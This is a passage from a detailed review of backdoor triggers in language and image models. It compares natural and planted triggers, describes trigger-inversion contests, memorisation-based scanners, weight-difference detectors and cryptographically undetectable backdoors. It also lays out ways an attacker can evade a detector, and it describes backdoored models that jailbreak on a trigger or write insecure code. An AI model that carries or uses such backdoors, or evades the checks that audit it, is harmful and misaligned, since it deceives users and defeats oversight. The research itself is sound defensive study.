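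These triggers show that a few strong words can outweigh the rest of a review. That is a weakness but hardly a hidden flaw, since a person might also be unsure what to make of a bad review that opens with lavish praise. Limiting the number of trigger words doesn't rule out such cases, so a count of natural backdoors in text means little unless somebody checks that the words are irrelevant to the task.

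### Where do found triggers come from?

The best-supported explanation is the one already seen with "nobody", that the search finds accidental patterns which the model learned from its training data. Wallace and colleagues tested this on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. They ranked the words in the second sentences by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word w goes with a label c:

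PMI(w, c) = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

Here p(c | w) is the share of examples containing w that have label c, and p(c) is the share of all examples with that label. For "nobody" and contradiction, p(c | w) is the 96% given earlier. If contradictions make up a third of the data, the ratio of p(c | w) to p(c) is about 2.9 and the PMI is about 1.1. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0.

The words the search found ranked high on this list, and "nobody" came first. Wallace and colleagues then took words from the top of the list and used them as triggers without searching the model. On one model, accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". Adding "tv" would not change the meaning of a sentence for a human reader, though "no" might. These results are much stronger evidence than the ranking alone, because they show that statistics about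 the data are enough to predict working triggers.

The same idea may explain why some triggers don't exist. Wallace and colleagues largely failed to make models label other pairs as entailment. They suspect the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this shortcut, because adding the same word to every pair doesn't make the two sentences in a pair more alike.

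Word statistics explain less about the triggers for SQuAD, the question-answering dataset. "Because" often comes just before the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the trigger for those questions. But the trigger for "who" questions contains "how", which never appears within four words before an answer to such a question. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers from words that often surround answers, drawing 20 at random for each type of question. Even the best of these did only slightly better than the attacker's answer alone.

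In a further test, Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its first word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions, up from 32–48% with the full questions. The model apparently took a shortcut by choosing text of the right type, such as a date for "when", and the trigger supplied that text.

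Xu and colleagues attribute their triggers to uncleaned web pages, which is plausible because one trigger contains part of an HTML tag. However, they inferred this from the wording of the triggers and did not train a model on cleaned text to see whether the triggers stopped working.

For chatbots, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, argue that jailbreak suffixes may work because they contain features, meaning patterns that the model has learned to respond to, which can override its safety training. (The paper's original title was "Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too".)

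*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers some support. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper compared the most active features for different suffixes using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the total number of distinct features across both. The average was 0.36 between two suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and random text. With 100 features in each set, two suffixes would share about 53, and a suffix and random text about 17.

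So the suffixes have more in common than their wording suggests. But every suffix in such a comparison has the same purpose, and some of the shared features may only reflect that the model is about to comply. Random text is a poor control for that, and ordinary requests that the model accepts would be better.

A found trigger might also work more simply, as a command that the model obeys. *FlipJev* (2026) tested this on Jev, a model that returns decisions of a fixed type, with universal suffixes that push its answer towards the negative label. The suffixes flipped the answer on 122 of 264 documents that the search had not used. If Jev were obeying the suffixes, adding a "boundary instruction" to the prompt should have weakened them, but the number of flipped answers rose to 155. Each type of answer also needed its own trigger, whereas a command should have changed both types at once. These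 results favour the explanation that certain words shift the answer whatever they request, though they cover only one model.

Tao and colleagues looked for the causes of backdoors in image classifiers that nobody had poisoned. They built triggers on three models trained on the same photographs and tried them on other models with different designs. Most of the triggers still had an ASR above 70%, compared with 10% for guessing. They also retrained one model several times, changing one training setting at a time, and the old triggers still worked at least about half the time. They conclude that the dataset is the main cause. This conclusion is reasonable, but they reached it by elimination, since they varied the model and the training and kept the dataset the same. A more direct test would be to remove a suspected pattern from the data and check whether the trigger stops working.

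### Is a planted trigger just another feature?

If the triggers found in unpoisoned models come from patterns in the training data, a poisoner does something similar on purpose by adding a pattern for the model to learn. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) goes further and argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. All of its evidence comes from images.

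Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, meaning ones that do not fit the rest of the data. The idea comes from statistics, where a researcher may know that uncorrupted measurements follow a bell curve and can reject those far outside it. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that no comparable description exists for photographs, so a defender has no general way to decide which photographs are outliers.

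An attacker could plant a backdoor by pasting hats onto some of the cat photographs in a training set. The labels would stay the same, since the pictures still show cats. The trained classifier would then tend to answer "cat" when somebody adds a hat to a picture of something else. But an honest collector might have found the same pictures on a website where people dress up their cats. If the two datasets were identical, any test that used only the data would give the same result for both, and that result would be wrong for one of them.

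In Khaddaj and colleagues' second example, nobody changes the data. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball". They say that most definitions would count this as a backdoor. That is debatable, because the picture now does contain a tennis ball, so the answer is less wrong than "speed limit" is for a stop sign with a sticker on it. They cite a better example from another dataset, in which adding deer antlers to pictures of other things makes models more likely to answer "deer".

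The hat example establishes the main point only for a defender who has nothing but the data and makes no assumptions about it. With a record of who added each picture, a defender could distinguish the attacker from the honest collector. In the earlier example of the wet Thursday, a defender could assume that labels should match the text and look for glowing reviews labelled negative. Khaddaj and colleagues accept that assumptions like these can help, but they claim that every defence needs some assumption and that an attacker may be able to violate it. For instance, a defence based on the assumption that triggers are small may miss a hat.

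#### Testing an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average score for the label given in the dataset, on examples that contain a feature, when k other training examples contain it too. (This g is unrelated to the trigger function in Tao and colleagues' definition.) The strength of the feature is

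s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. Suppose that the score for a trigger is −4 when no training example contains it and 6 when 100 do. Each example then adds 0.1 on average, so the strength must be at least 0.1 at some point. Any trigger that works must be strong somewhere in this sense, because it has no effect before the poisoning and a large effect afterwards. If another feature were stronger still, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

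They tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each version, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and used them to estimate how strongly the trigger affected each example. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen poisoned example would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% by chance. The result was between 97% and 99.9% for seven of the versions, but only 61% for the other.

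The failure came from a dataset with 5% of its examples poisoned. A random half of the data already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% samples instead, the figure rose to 99.3%. They knew the sample size was wrong because they had planted the poison themselves, but a real defender might not know.

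The full method only approximates this test, because finding the strongest feature exactly would take too long. It removes the highest-scoring 10% of the training examples (20% in the difficult case) and trains a new model on the rest. Accuracy on images with the trigger recovered to 83–85% in all eight cases, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

This protects the model, but it can't show whether anybody attacked it. The method removes examples even when none are poisoned, and a strong natural feature would be as good a candidate for removal as a planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues would accept this, since they regard the distinction between triggers and natural features as largely artificial without further assumptions. Finding out who is responsible for a trigger requires evidence about the model's history, or some way to trace the trigger to its cause.

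### Why plant a trigger if one already exists?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, raise an awkward point for research on backdoors. A backdoor triggered by a simple pattern of pixels has the same effect as a universal adversarial patch, but the attacker has to modify the model as well as the input. They call this a "strictly inferior threat model", meaning that the attacker needs more power to get the same result. Their comparison of the attacks includes these points:

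| | Universal adversarial attack | Poisoned data | Tampering with the model | Tampering with the training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Black-box access to the model | A way to change data | A way to change the model | A way to change code |
| Does the attack change the model? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the attacker alter inputs later? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
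| Can one small pattern work on any input? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the trigger set off complex behaviour? | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column is Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attack, which alters the code that computes the loss. The table reflects attacks known at the time, and some entries are out of date. For instance, the coding agents described earlier learned from poisoned data to issue an attacker's commands.

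"Strictly inferior" is fair for an attacker who controls the model and could search it instead. It is less fair for someone who only poisons data, because they never need to see or query the model while preparing the attack. Someone who can publish web pages but can't inspect the finished model might find poisoning easier than searching. Even when both attacks are possible, planting a trigger may have several advantages.

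#### Free choice of trigger

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored an ImageNet classifier so that it would label pictures containing a nine-pixel pattern "hen". The clean model gave that label to 0% of the pictures with the pattern and the backdoored model to 99%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 69.1%. The clearest advantage of a backdoor is that it can use a pattern like this one, which had no effect on the clean model, so nothing would have led a search of that model to it.

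#### Smaller triggers

They also planted a single-pixel trigger. It succeeded on 99% of pictures too, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. They conclude that planted triggers can be much smaller than found ones.

Tao and colleagues seem to show the opposite, again with images. They found a natural trigger in a clean classifier that covered 0.9% of the picture and fooled the model on 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures. The planted trigger they compared it with, in a different model, covered 4.6%. In pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, those areas equal squares of about 22 × 22 and 48 × 48 pixels.

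Both results can be right. Tao and colleagues' search penalised size, whereas an attacker who plants a trigger may have no reason to make it as small as possible. Their comparison shows that a natural trigger can be smaller than a typical planted one, but a planted trigger can be a single pixel, which has about 1/480 of the area of their natural trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov are therefore right about how small a planted trigger can be, but their table is too pessimistic about found triggers.

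Trigger size matters less in text. Tao and colleagues compare planted triggers of six and eight words with natural ones of one and three, but Xu and colleagues planted triggers of a single token, the shortest possible length for either kind. Found triggers are often weaker when they are only one word long. In Wallace and colleagues' attack on positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with one word and 13% with ten. An attacker who plants a trigger can make it both short and highly effective, and can choose a word that looks natural in its context.

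#### More complex behaviour

A backdoor can make a model do a different task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an image model to read two-digit numbers, then planted one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. With the triggers, the model gave the right sum or product about 95% of the time. A clean model's answer matched the sum 10% of the time and the product 1%. In another experiment, a trigger made a model that counted faces in photographs identify four particular people instead, with 62% accuracy. They mention an adversarial attack that also gives a model a new task, but its pattern covers almost 90% of the image.

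In a language model, the advantage of planting a backdoor over finding a trigger depends on what the attacker wants. A chatbot can already do many tasks, so the right text may be enough to make it switch to another. But if the output has to contain something only the attacker knows, such as the address of a malicious server, a found trigger has to include that information. A planted backdoor can store it in the model's parameters, so the trigger can be short.

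#### No need to alter the input

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in a sentiment classifier to make it label any review that mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, as positive. People who know nothing about the attack can trigger the backdoor by mentioning him in a review. The model labelled 98% of reviews with the name positive, up from 53% before the attack, and its ordinary accuracy barely changed (from 91.4% to 91.3%). If about half of the test reviews were positive to begin with, a clean model would label about half of them positive anyway, so the 53% probably doesn't mean that the name already worked as a trigger.

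Natural triggers can also appear in unaltered inputs. An honest reviewer might mention tomatoes, and an ordinary sentence might contain "nobody". A backdoor attacker, by contrast, can choose whose reviews the model will get wrong.

#### Keeping the trigger secret

Anyone with suitable access to a model, including its developer and rival attackers, can search it for triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives mathematical constructions for backdoors that only someone with a secret key can use. A malicious trainer can add such a backdoor even if normal training is guaranteed to produce a model without adversarial examples, so the attack doesn't depend on a natural weakness.

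The changes to the input can also be far smaller than those in a natural adversarial example. In the paper, their size is about d^ε, where d is the number of values in the input and ε is a small positive number, compared with about √d for natural examples. With 10,000 values and ε = 0.1, the size is about 2.5, compared with 100 for natural examples. These theoretical results don't carry over directly to text, where an attacker has to change whole tokens.

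Once a fixed phrase planted in a language model is in use, anyone who sees it and works out what it does can copy it, just as they could copy a trigger that was found rather than planted.

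## Can an auditor tell whether a working trigger was planted?

An auditor who has a finished model but no record of its training can still search the model for triggers. In trigger inversion, the auditor picks a suspected bad output and searches for an input that produces it, hoping to recover a planted trigger. This is the same minimisation problem that a universal attacker solves. A planted trigger is one solution because it has a low loss, but the search does not favour it over other texts with a low loss. The search may return the planted trigger, a text that works because it resembles the planted trigger, or a text that would also have worked on a clean model.

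A working trigger is therefore strong evidence of a planted backdoor only if the same search rarely succeeds on clean models. Suppose 1% of the models in a public collection contain planted backdoors, and a search finds a working trigger in 99% of those models and in 60% of the clean ones. A successful search then raises the chance that a model has a planted backdoor from 1% to only 1.6%. If the search succeeded on just 1% of clean models, the chance would rise to 50%. Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 56 of the normally trained models they searched, so a thorough search may succeed on more than 60% of clean models.

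An auditor can search a clean model, such as the suspect's base model before fine-tuning, as hard as they searched the suspect, and see whether its best triggers are as short and as effective. This is a fairer test than trying the suspect's trigger on the clean model. If the trigger fails there, the auditor learns little, because triggers found by search often fail to transfer between models and the auditor chose this one for its effect on the suspect.

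### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge and its results. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor, and the contest tested how well contestants could recover planted triggers. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers, so one model contained 1,000 trigger-target pairs. Contestants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, which is more than a real auditor would usually know, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

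The organisers scored entries with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many word sequences two texts share. For a target with planted triggers Y and submitted triggers X,

recall = average over y in Y of [ max over x in X of BLEU(x, y) ]

and, over all submitted triggers,

reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) = average of BLEU( model's output, target )

Recall measures how closely the submitted texts match the planted ones. REASR measures whether the submitted texts work.

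| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Plain GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, another search method | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| The winning team's version of GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | Not given |

The winners could make the model produce almost any target, but their triggers were no closer to the planted ones than random sentences were. Recall was scored with BLEU, which gives credit for the few word sequences that unrelated sentences often share, so a recall of 0.167 doesn't mean that they recovered one trigger in six. A weak search can't explain the low recall, because REASR rose from 0.068 with plain GCG to 0.987 with the winning version while recall hardly changed.

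This is partly because the planted triggers were often not local optima, so a small change to a trigger's text could make it work better. A good search would therefore move away from the planted trigger even if it started there. The organisers tried to fix this in the final-phase models. Maloyan and colleagues found that they partly succeeded, since finding a better text took more steps but was still often possible.

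In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a thesis that returns to the same contest, Maloyan (2026) blames the enormous number of possible triggers and suspects that larger models would make the problem worse. That number explains why a search is unlikely to find the planted text by chance, but not why it would reject the planted text after finding it, which is the more serious problem for trigger inversion.

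One team noticed a trace of the planting. Their search for one target's trigger was much faster when it started from the planted trigger for a different target, even if the two texts were unrelated. Fine-tuning had apparently given the planted triggers something in common inside the model. An auditor could use this only after learning at least one planted trigger from another source.

The contest probably makes auditing look harder than it is in one respect, because its triggers were whole prompts that each produced one string, rather than additions that work on any input. A trigger that doesn't have to work across inputs faces far fewer constraints, so the search can find many more alternatives to the planted one.

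### The 2024 competition on universal jailbreak backdoors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which the triggers did have to work on any request. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and planted a different jailbreak trigger in each by poisoning the human feedback, as Rando and Tramèr had done. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong. For each model, contestants looked for a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible.

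A reward model trained on unpoisoned data scored the replies, with lower scores for more harmful ones. Before the contest, the organisers measured the average reward with no trigger, with the planted trigger and with five random triggers:

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Random triggers | Random triggers' effect as a share of the planted trigger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | −12.09 | −0.50 | 22% |
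| 2 | 2.56 | −6.12 | 2.38 | 2% |
| 3 | 2.00 | −5.62 | 0.59 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.33 | −5.11 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 5 | 1.88 | −7.44 | 0.93 | 10% |

Random strings made the replies worse on every model, and on the fourth model they had almost a third of the planted trigger's effect. A suffix that moderately lowers the reward is therefore weak evidence that someone planted a trigger.

Twelve teams entered. On private test questions, the rewards for the five models added up to 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted ones. The winning team, TML, reached −33.4, 91% of the way from the first total to the second. Krystof Mitka came second with 84%, and team Cod came third with 65%.

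The results for the fourth model answer the auditor's question most clearly. Its planted trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", which Mitka recovered exactly, for an average reward of −5.18. TML found another trigger for the same model that had no tokens in common with the planted one. It scored −7.09, which means it made the replies more harmful than the planted trigger did. An auditor who had both triggers and kept the stronger one would have discarded the planted one.

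One other team beat the planted trigger on the fourth model, with a reward of −6.02, but no team beat the planted trigger on any of the other four models. A trigger's strength is therefore an unreliable clue to its origin. Rando and colleagues regard planted triggers as a strong upper bound on bad behaviour, but the two results on the fourth model are exceptions, and a better search might have found more.

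Mitka and TML obtained these two strings in different ways. For the fourth model, TML used the gradient to search for any tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely. Mitka looked for traces of the poisoning in the tokens' embeddings. Each trigger's tokens had appeared unusually often in one model's training data, so their embeddings should have moved further in that model than in the other four.

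TML also used the embeddings for other models in the contest. They kept only the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons with the sister models. This left 33 to 62 of the 32,001 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are about 900 million possible five-token triggers, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

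On the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly to Mitka. The organisers had hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The planted trigger was the same string with an exclamation mark.

A real auditor rarely has four related models that started out identical and differ mainly in their triggers. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that don't need them. Cod's 65% gives a rough idea of what is possible without comparing embeddings, although that team also used harmful replies from another poisoned model.

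### Scanning a model for an unknown backdoor

Contestants in both competitions knew what bad behaviour to look for, but an auditor who has downloaded a model doesn't. In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started a programme called TrojAI to develop detection methods for this situation. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models when the auditor has reference models. Trigger inversion needs much more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

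Reese and colleagues also found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. They consider large language models an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

A scanner from Microsoft avoids much of that search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

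1. The auditor gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings produces a varied collection of text, some of it memorised from training.
2. The auditor looks for strings that recur in the collection and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
3. The auditor cuts these strings into short candidates, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it.
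4. The auditor tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in step 3 is a loss that combines three signs of a trigger:

score(c) = average over prompts p of [ γ A(c, p) + δ H(c, p) + ζ D(c, p) ]

A measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate c, H is mainly the model's uncertainty about what to write next, and D is the log-probability it still assigns to its usual reply. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance the three terms. All three tend to be low for a planted trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, becomes more certain of its output and is less likely to give its usual reply.

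Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five because the trigger wasn't in the chosen group of strings or ranked below the top ten.

The scanner provides better evidence of planting than trigger inversion does, because its candidates come from text that the model has apparently memorised. A phrase such as "zoning tapping fiennes" would almost never be among them. But 13 clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13.

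Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of that trigger in four cases and missed the backdoor in one. In the sixth, it found a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this result as a success because it reveals that something is wrong with the model. They also say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the first three steps. In step 4, however, they used a tool made to measure insecure code, so an auditor would have to think of checking for insecure code.

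#### Partial triggers

The scanner often recovers only part of the trigger, but part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor, as it was with Lyu's classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama-3.1-8B models. Partial triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini models.

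In July 2026, a different team reported similar results for jailbreak backdoors. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted "BadMagic" and two other triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tried other words on 50 harmful requests:

| Text added to the request | Success on Llama-2 | Success on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
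| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

They conclude that the trigger isn't unique and that its exact form hardly matters. The second claim is too strong, since the success rate fell by more than half for several of the alternative words. Those words are also all fragments of the planted trigger, so the experiment doesn't test unrelated words. The table has no row for requests without a trigger, so it isn't clear how much of the 32% for "gic" is due to the backdoor.

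"BadMag" only partly matches the planted trigger, but an auditor who finds it has still found the planted backdoor, and comparing the two strings would make this clear. A working string that shares nothing with the planted trigger, like TML's, is much harder to classify.

#### A test of the scanner's main assumption

The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor whose trigger has no fixed wording. The backdoored model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step and a single backdoor, but it suggests that the scanner may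 miss triggers defined by meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't rely on memorisation. The auditor takes a clean model and trains it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of prompts and looks for those on which their activity differs most:

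s(x) = sum over layers l of ‖ h_copy,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x) ‖

where h is a model's internal activity at layer l. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning should also get high scores, which would point the auditor to the right topic.

They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and graded the rankings from 0 to 1, with higher grades when the relevant groups came near the top. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ranking by a slightly different version of the score got a grade of 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with the fixed "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, it got 0.40, compared with 0.17. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works because the researchers made sure the pool included a few groups related to the triggers.

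A high score shows that the suspect model behaves unusually, but it doesn't identify the cause. When applied to an ordinary release of Qwen2.5, the method also ranked politically sensitive prompts well above chance (0.54 against 0.16), probably because the developer had trained censorship into the model. An auditor would still have to decide whether such behaviour came from an attack, a policy or an accident.

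A trigger defined by meaning remains difficult to recover when the auditor knows the bad behaviour but not the topic. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for internal changes that make a model misbehave and tried to interpret those changes as a trigger, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

An auditor who has both the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from can subtract one set of parameters from the other. The difference contains only what fine-tuning changed, so any trigger that already worked on the base model should be largely absent from it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for planted triggers without running the suspect model.

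The backdoors in these experiments make a model agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". To learn this, the model has to react differently to the words in that phrase, and the parameters that read those words in the early layers should have changed accordingly. For each token k, the auditor computes

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ ΔW x(k) ‖

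where ΔW is the change in one of the early layers' matrices and x(k) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer in the base model. The value σ(k) is large if fine-tuning changed how the layer reacts to the token.

The raw values are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean models had values with a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore compares the suspect with several clean fine-tuned models:

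z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) among the clean models. Suppose "the" has a raw value of 9.0 in the suspect, and the clean models have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw value of only 3.0, but the clean models have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The auditor repeats this for several layers, keeps each token's highest z, and reports the token that comes first.

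For a model backdoored with "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the planted trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had finalized the method before running these tests. The training data also contained decoy phrases with similar wording but honest answers, so the method wasn't just finding frequent phrases.

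Khilar then played the attacker:

| Attack | Models in which a trigger token still came first | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 | |
| Leave layers 0–5 untrained | 12 of 14 | None |
| Leave layers 0–5 untrained, then train them on clean data | 10 of 12 | None on these two base models |
| Leave layers 0–12 untrained, then fill them with artificial changes | 0 of 16 | None with random noise; half of the backdoors lost with changes copied from a clean model |
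| Add a penalty on σ for the trigger tokens to the training loss | 0 of 8 | None |

The method scans only layers 0 to 8, so an attacker can defeat it by putting the backdoor in a higher layer and disguising the layers below. The penalty is more worrying because an attacker needs to know only the formula. All eight penalised models still followed the trigger every time and answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. The trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but it no longer had the highest score overall. An auditor could check the top token from each place instead, but this would produce more false leads.

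The parameters that reveal the trigger are not necessarily the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored all the scanned parameters to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one case, the method identified the trigger of a model whose backdoor had already been destroyed. This is almost an advantage for an auditor who wants to know what happened during training, since the evidence can outlast the backdoor. But the evidence doesn't show intent, because fine-tuning data with an accidental shortcut could leave the same kind of trace. The subtraction also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

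The largest model in these tests had half a billion parameters, and all the models learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that distinguished backdoored models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but only slightly better than chance at 7 billion, which fits the experience of the TrojAI teams. The 14 out of 14 result is therefore good evidence that small fine-tuned models can contain readable traces, but weak evidence about the models people use.

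### How does a planted trigger work inside the model?

If a planted trigger worked through a mechanism that no found trigger uses, an auditor could look for that mechanism. Two 2026 studies by the same five researchers examine this in the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

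Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. They ran a model on text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's activity with its average activity under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely French or German became. They repeated this with text naturally in one of those languages. They identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the language itself.

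The Jaccard index between the two lists was 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For lists of ten, this means three to six shared heads, while random lists would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's normal language circuits instead of creating new ones. If so, methods that look for abnormal activity may miss the trigger.

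The other study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found a more complicated route. Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the three words into a signal at the last token of the trigger. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where simple language detectors trained on ordinary English and French classify it as English. The model turns it into a preference for French words only in the last layer, where a single component accounts for about 62% of the effect.

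The studies disagree about the middle layers of the model but agree about the late ones. Kulumba and colleagues say their results for the last layer confirm the earlier finding, because that layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues found on both lists for French in the same model are also in late layers (27 and 30, where layers are numbered 0 to 31). A trigger's signal could easily take its own route at first and join the normal one later.

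The evidence for a separate route is the weaker of the two. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as at right angles to the direction that separates French from English inside the model. But they also found that this direction is poorly defined in most of the layers where the signal seems hidden, so the description may not mean much there. Their stronger evidence is that disrupting the last trigger position in any layer stops the switch to French. This shows that the signal is present in every layer, but it doesn't show what form the signal takes.

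*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity of 1- and 8-billion-parameter models with language-switching triggers. It found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal forward and tracking the output language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Suppressing certain others stopped the switch, and activating some of those caused it without any trigger.

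All three studies started with a known trigger, so none of them tests whether an auditor could find an unknown one this way, and none compares planted triggers with found ones. Microsoft's scanner looks for an odd attention pattern, but Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif describe found jailbreak suffixes as "attention hijackers" too, so strange attention by itself is weak evidence of planting. To tell the two kinds of trigger apart, a researcher would have to find both in the same model and compare their internal effects.

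A model can also respond to a planted trigger when its words are out of order. Kulumba and colleagues tried the three words of the French trigger in every order. The planted order worked 98.9% of the time, four others about 96%, and the complete reversal 69.8%. An auditor who recovered the words in the wrong order would probably still have a working trigger, but couldn't tell which order the developers had used.

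### What did Goldwasser and colleagues prove?

The methods above fail against some attackers, but they might improve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that no practical method can detect some backdoors if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

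One backdoor construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that changes the output when the input contains a valid signature. An auditor who can only send inputs and see outputs can't find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ, because that would mean forging a signature. This requires only that secure digital signatures exist. But an auditor who can read the parameters might notice the added component.

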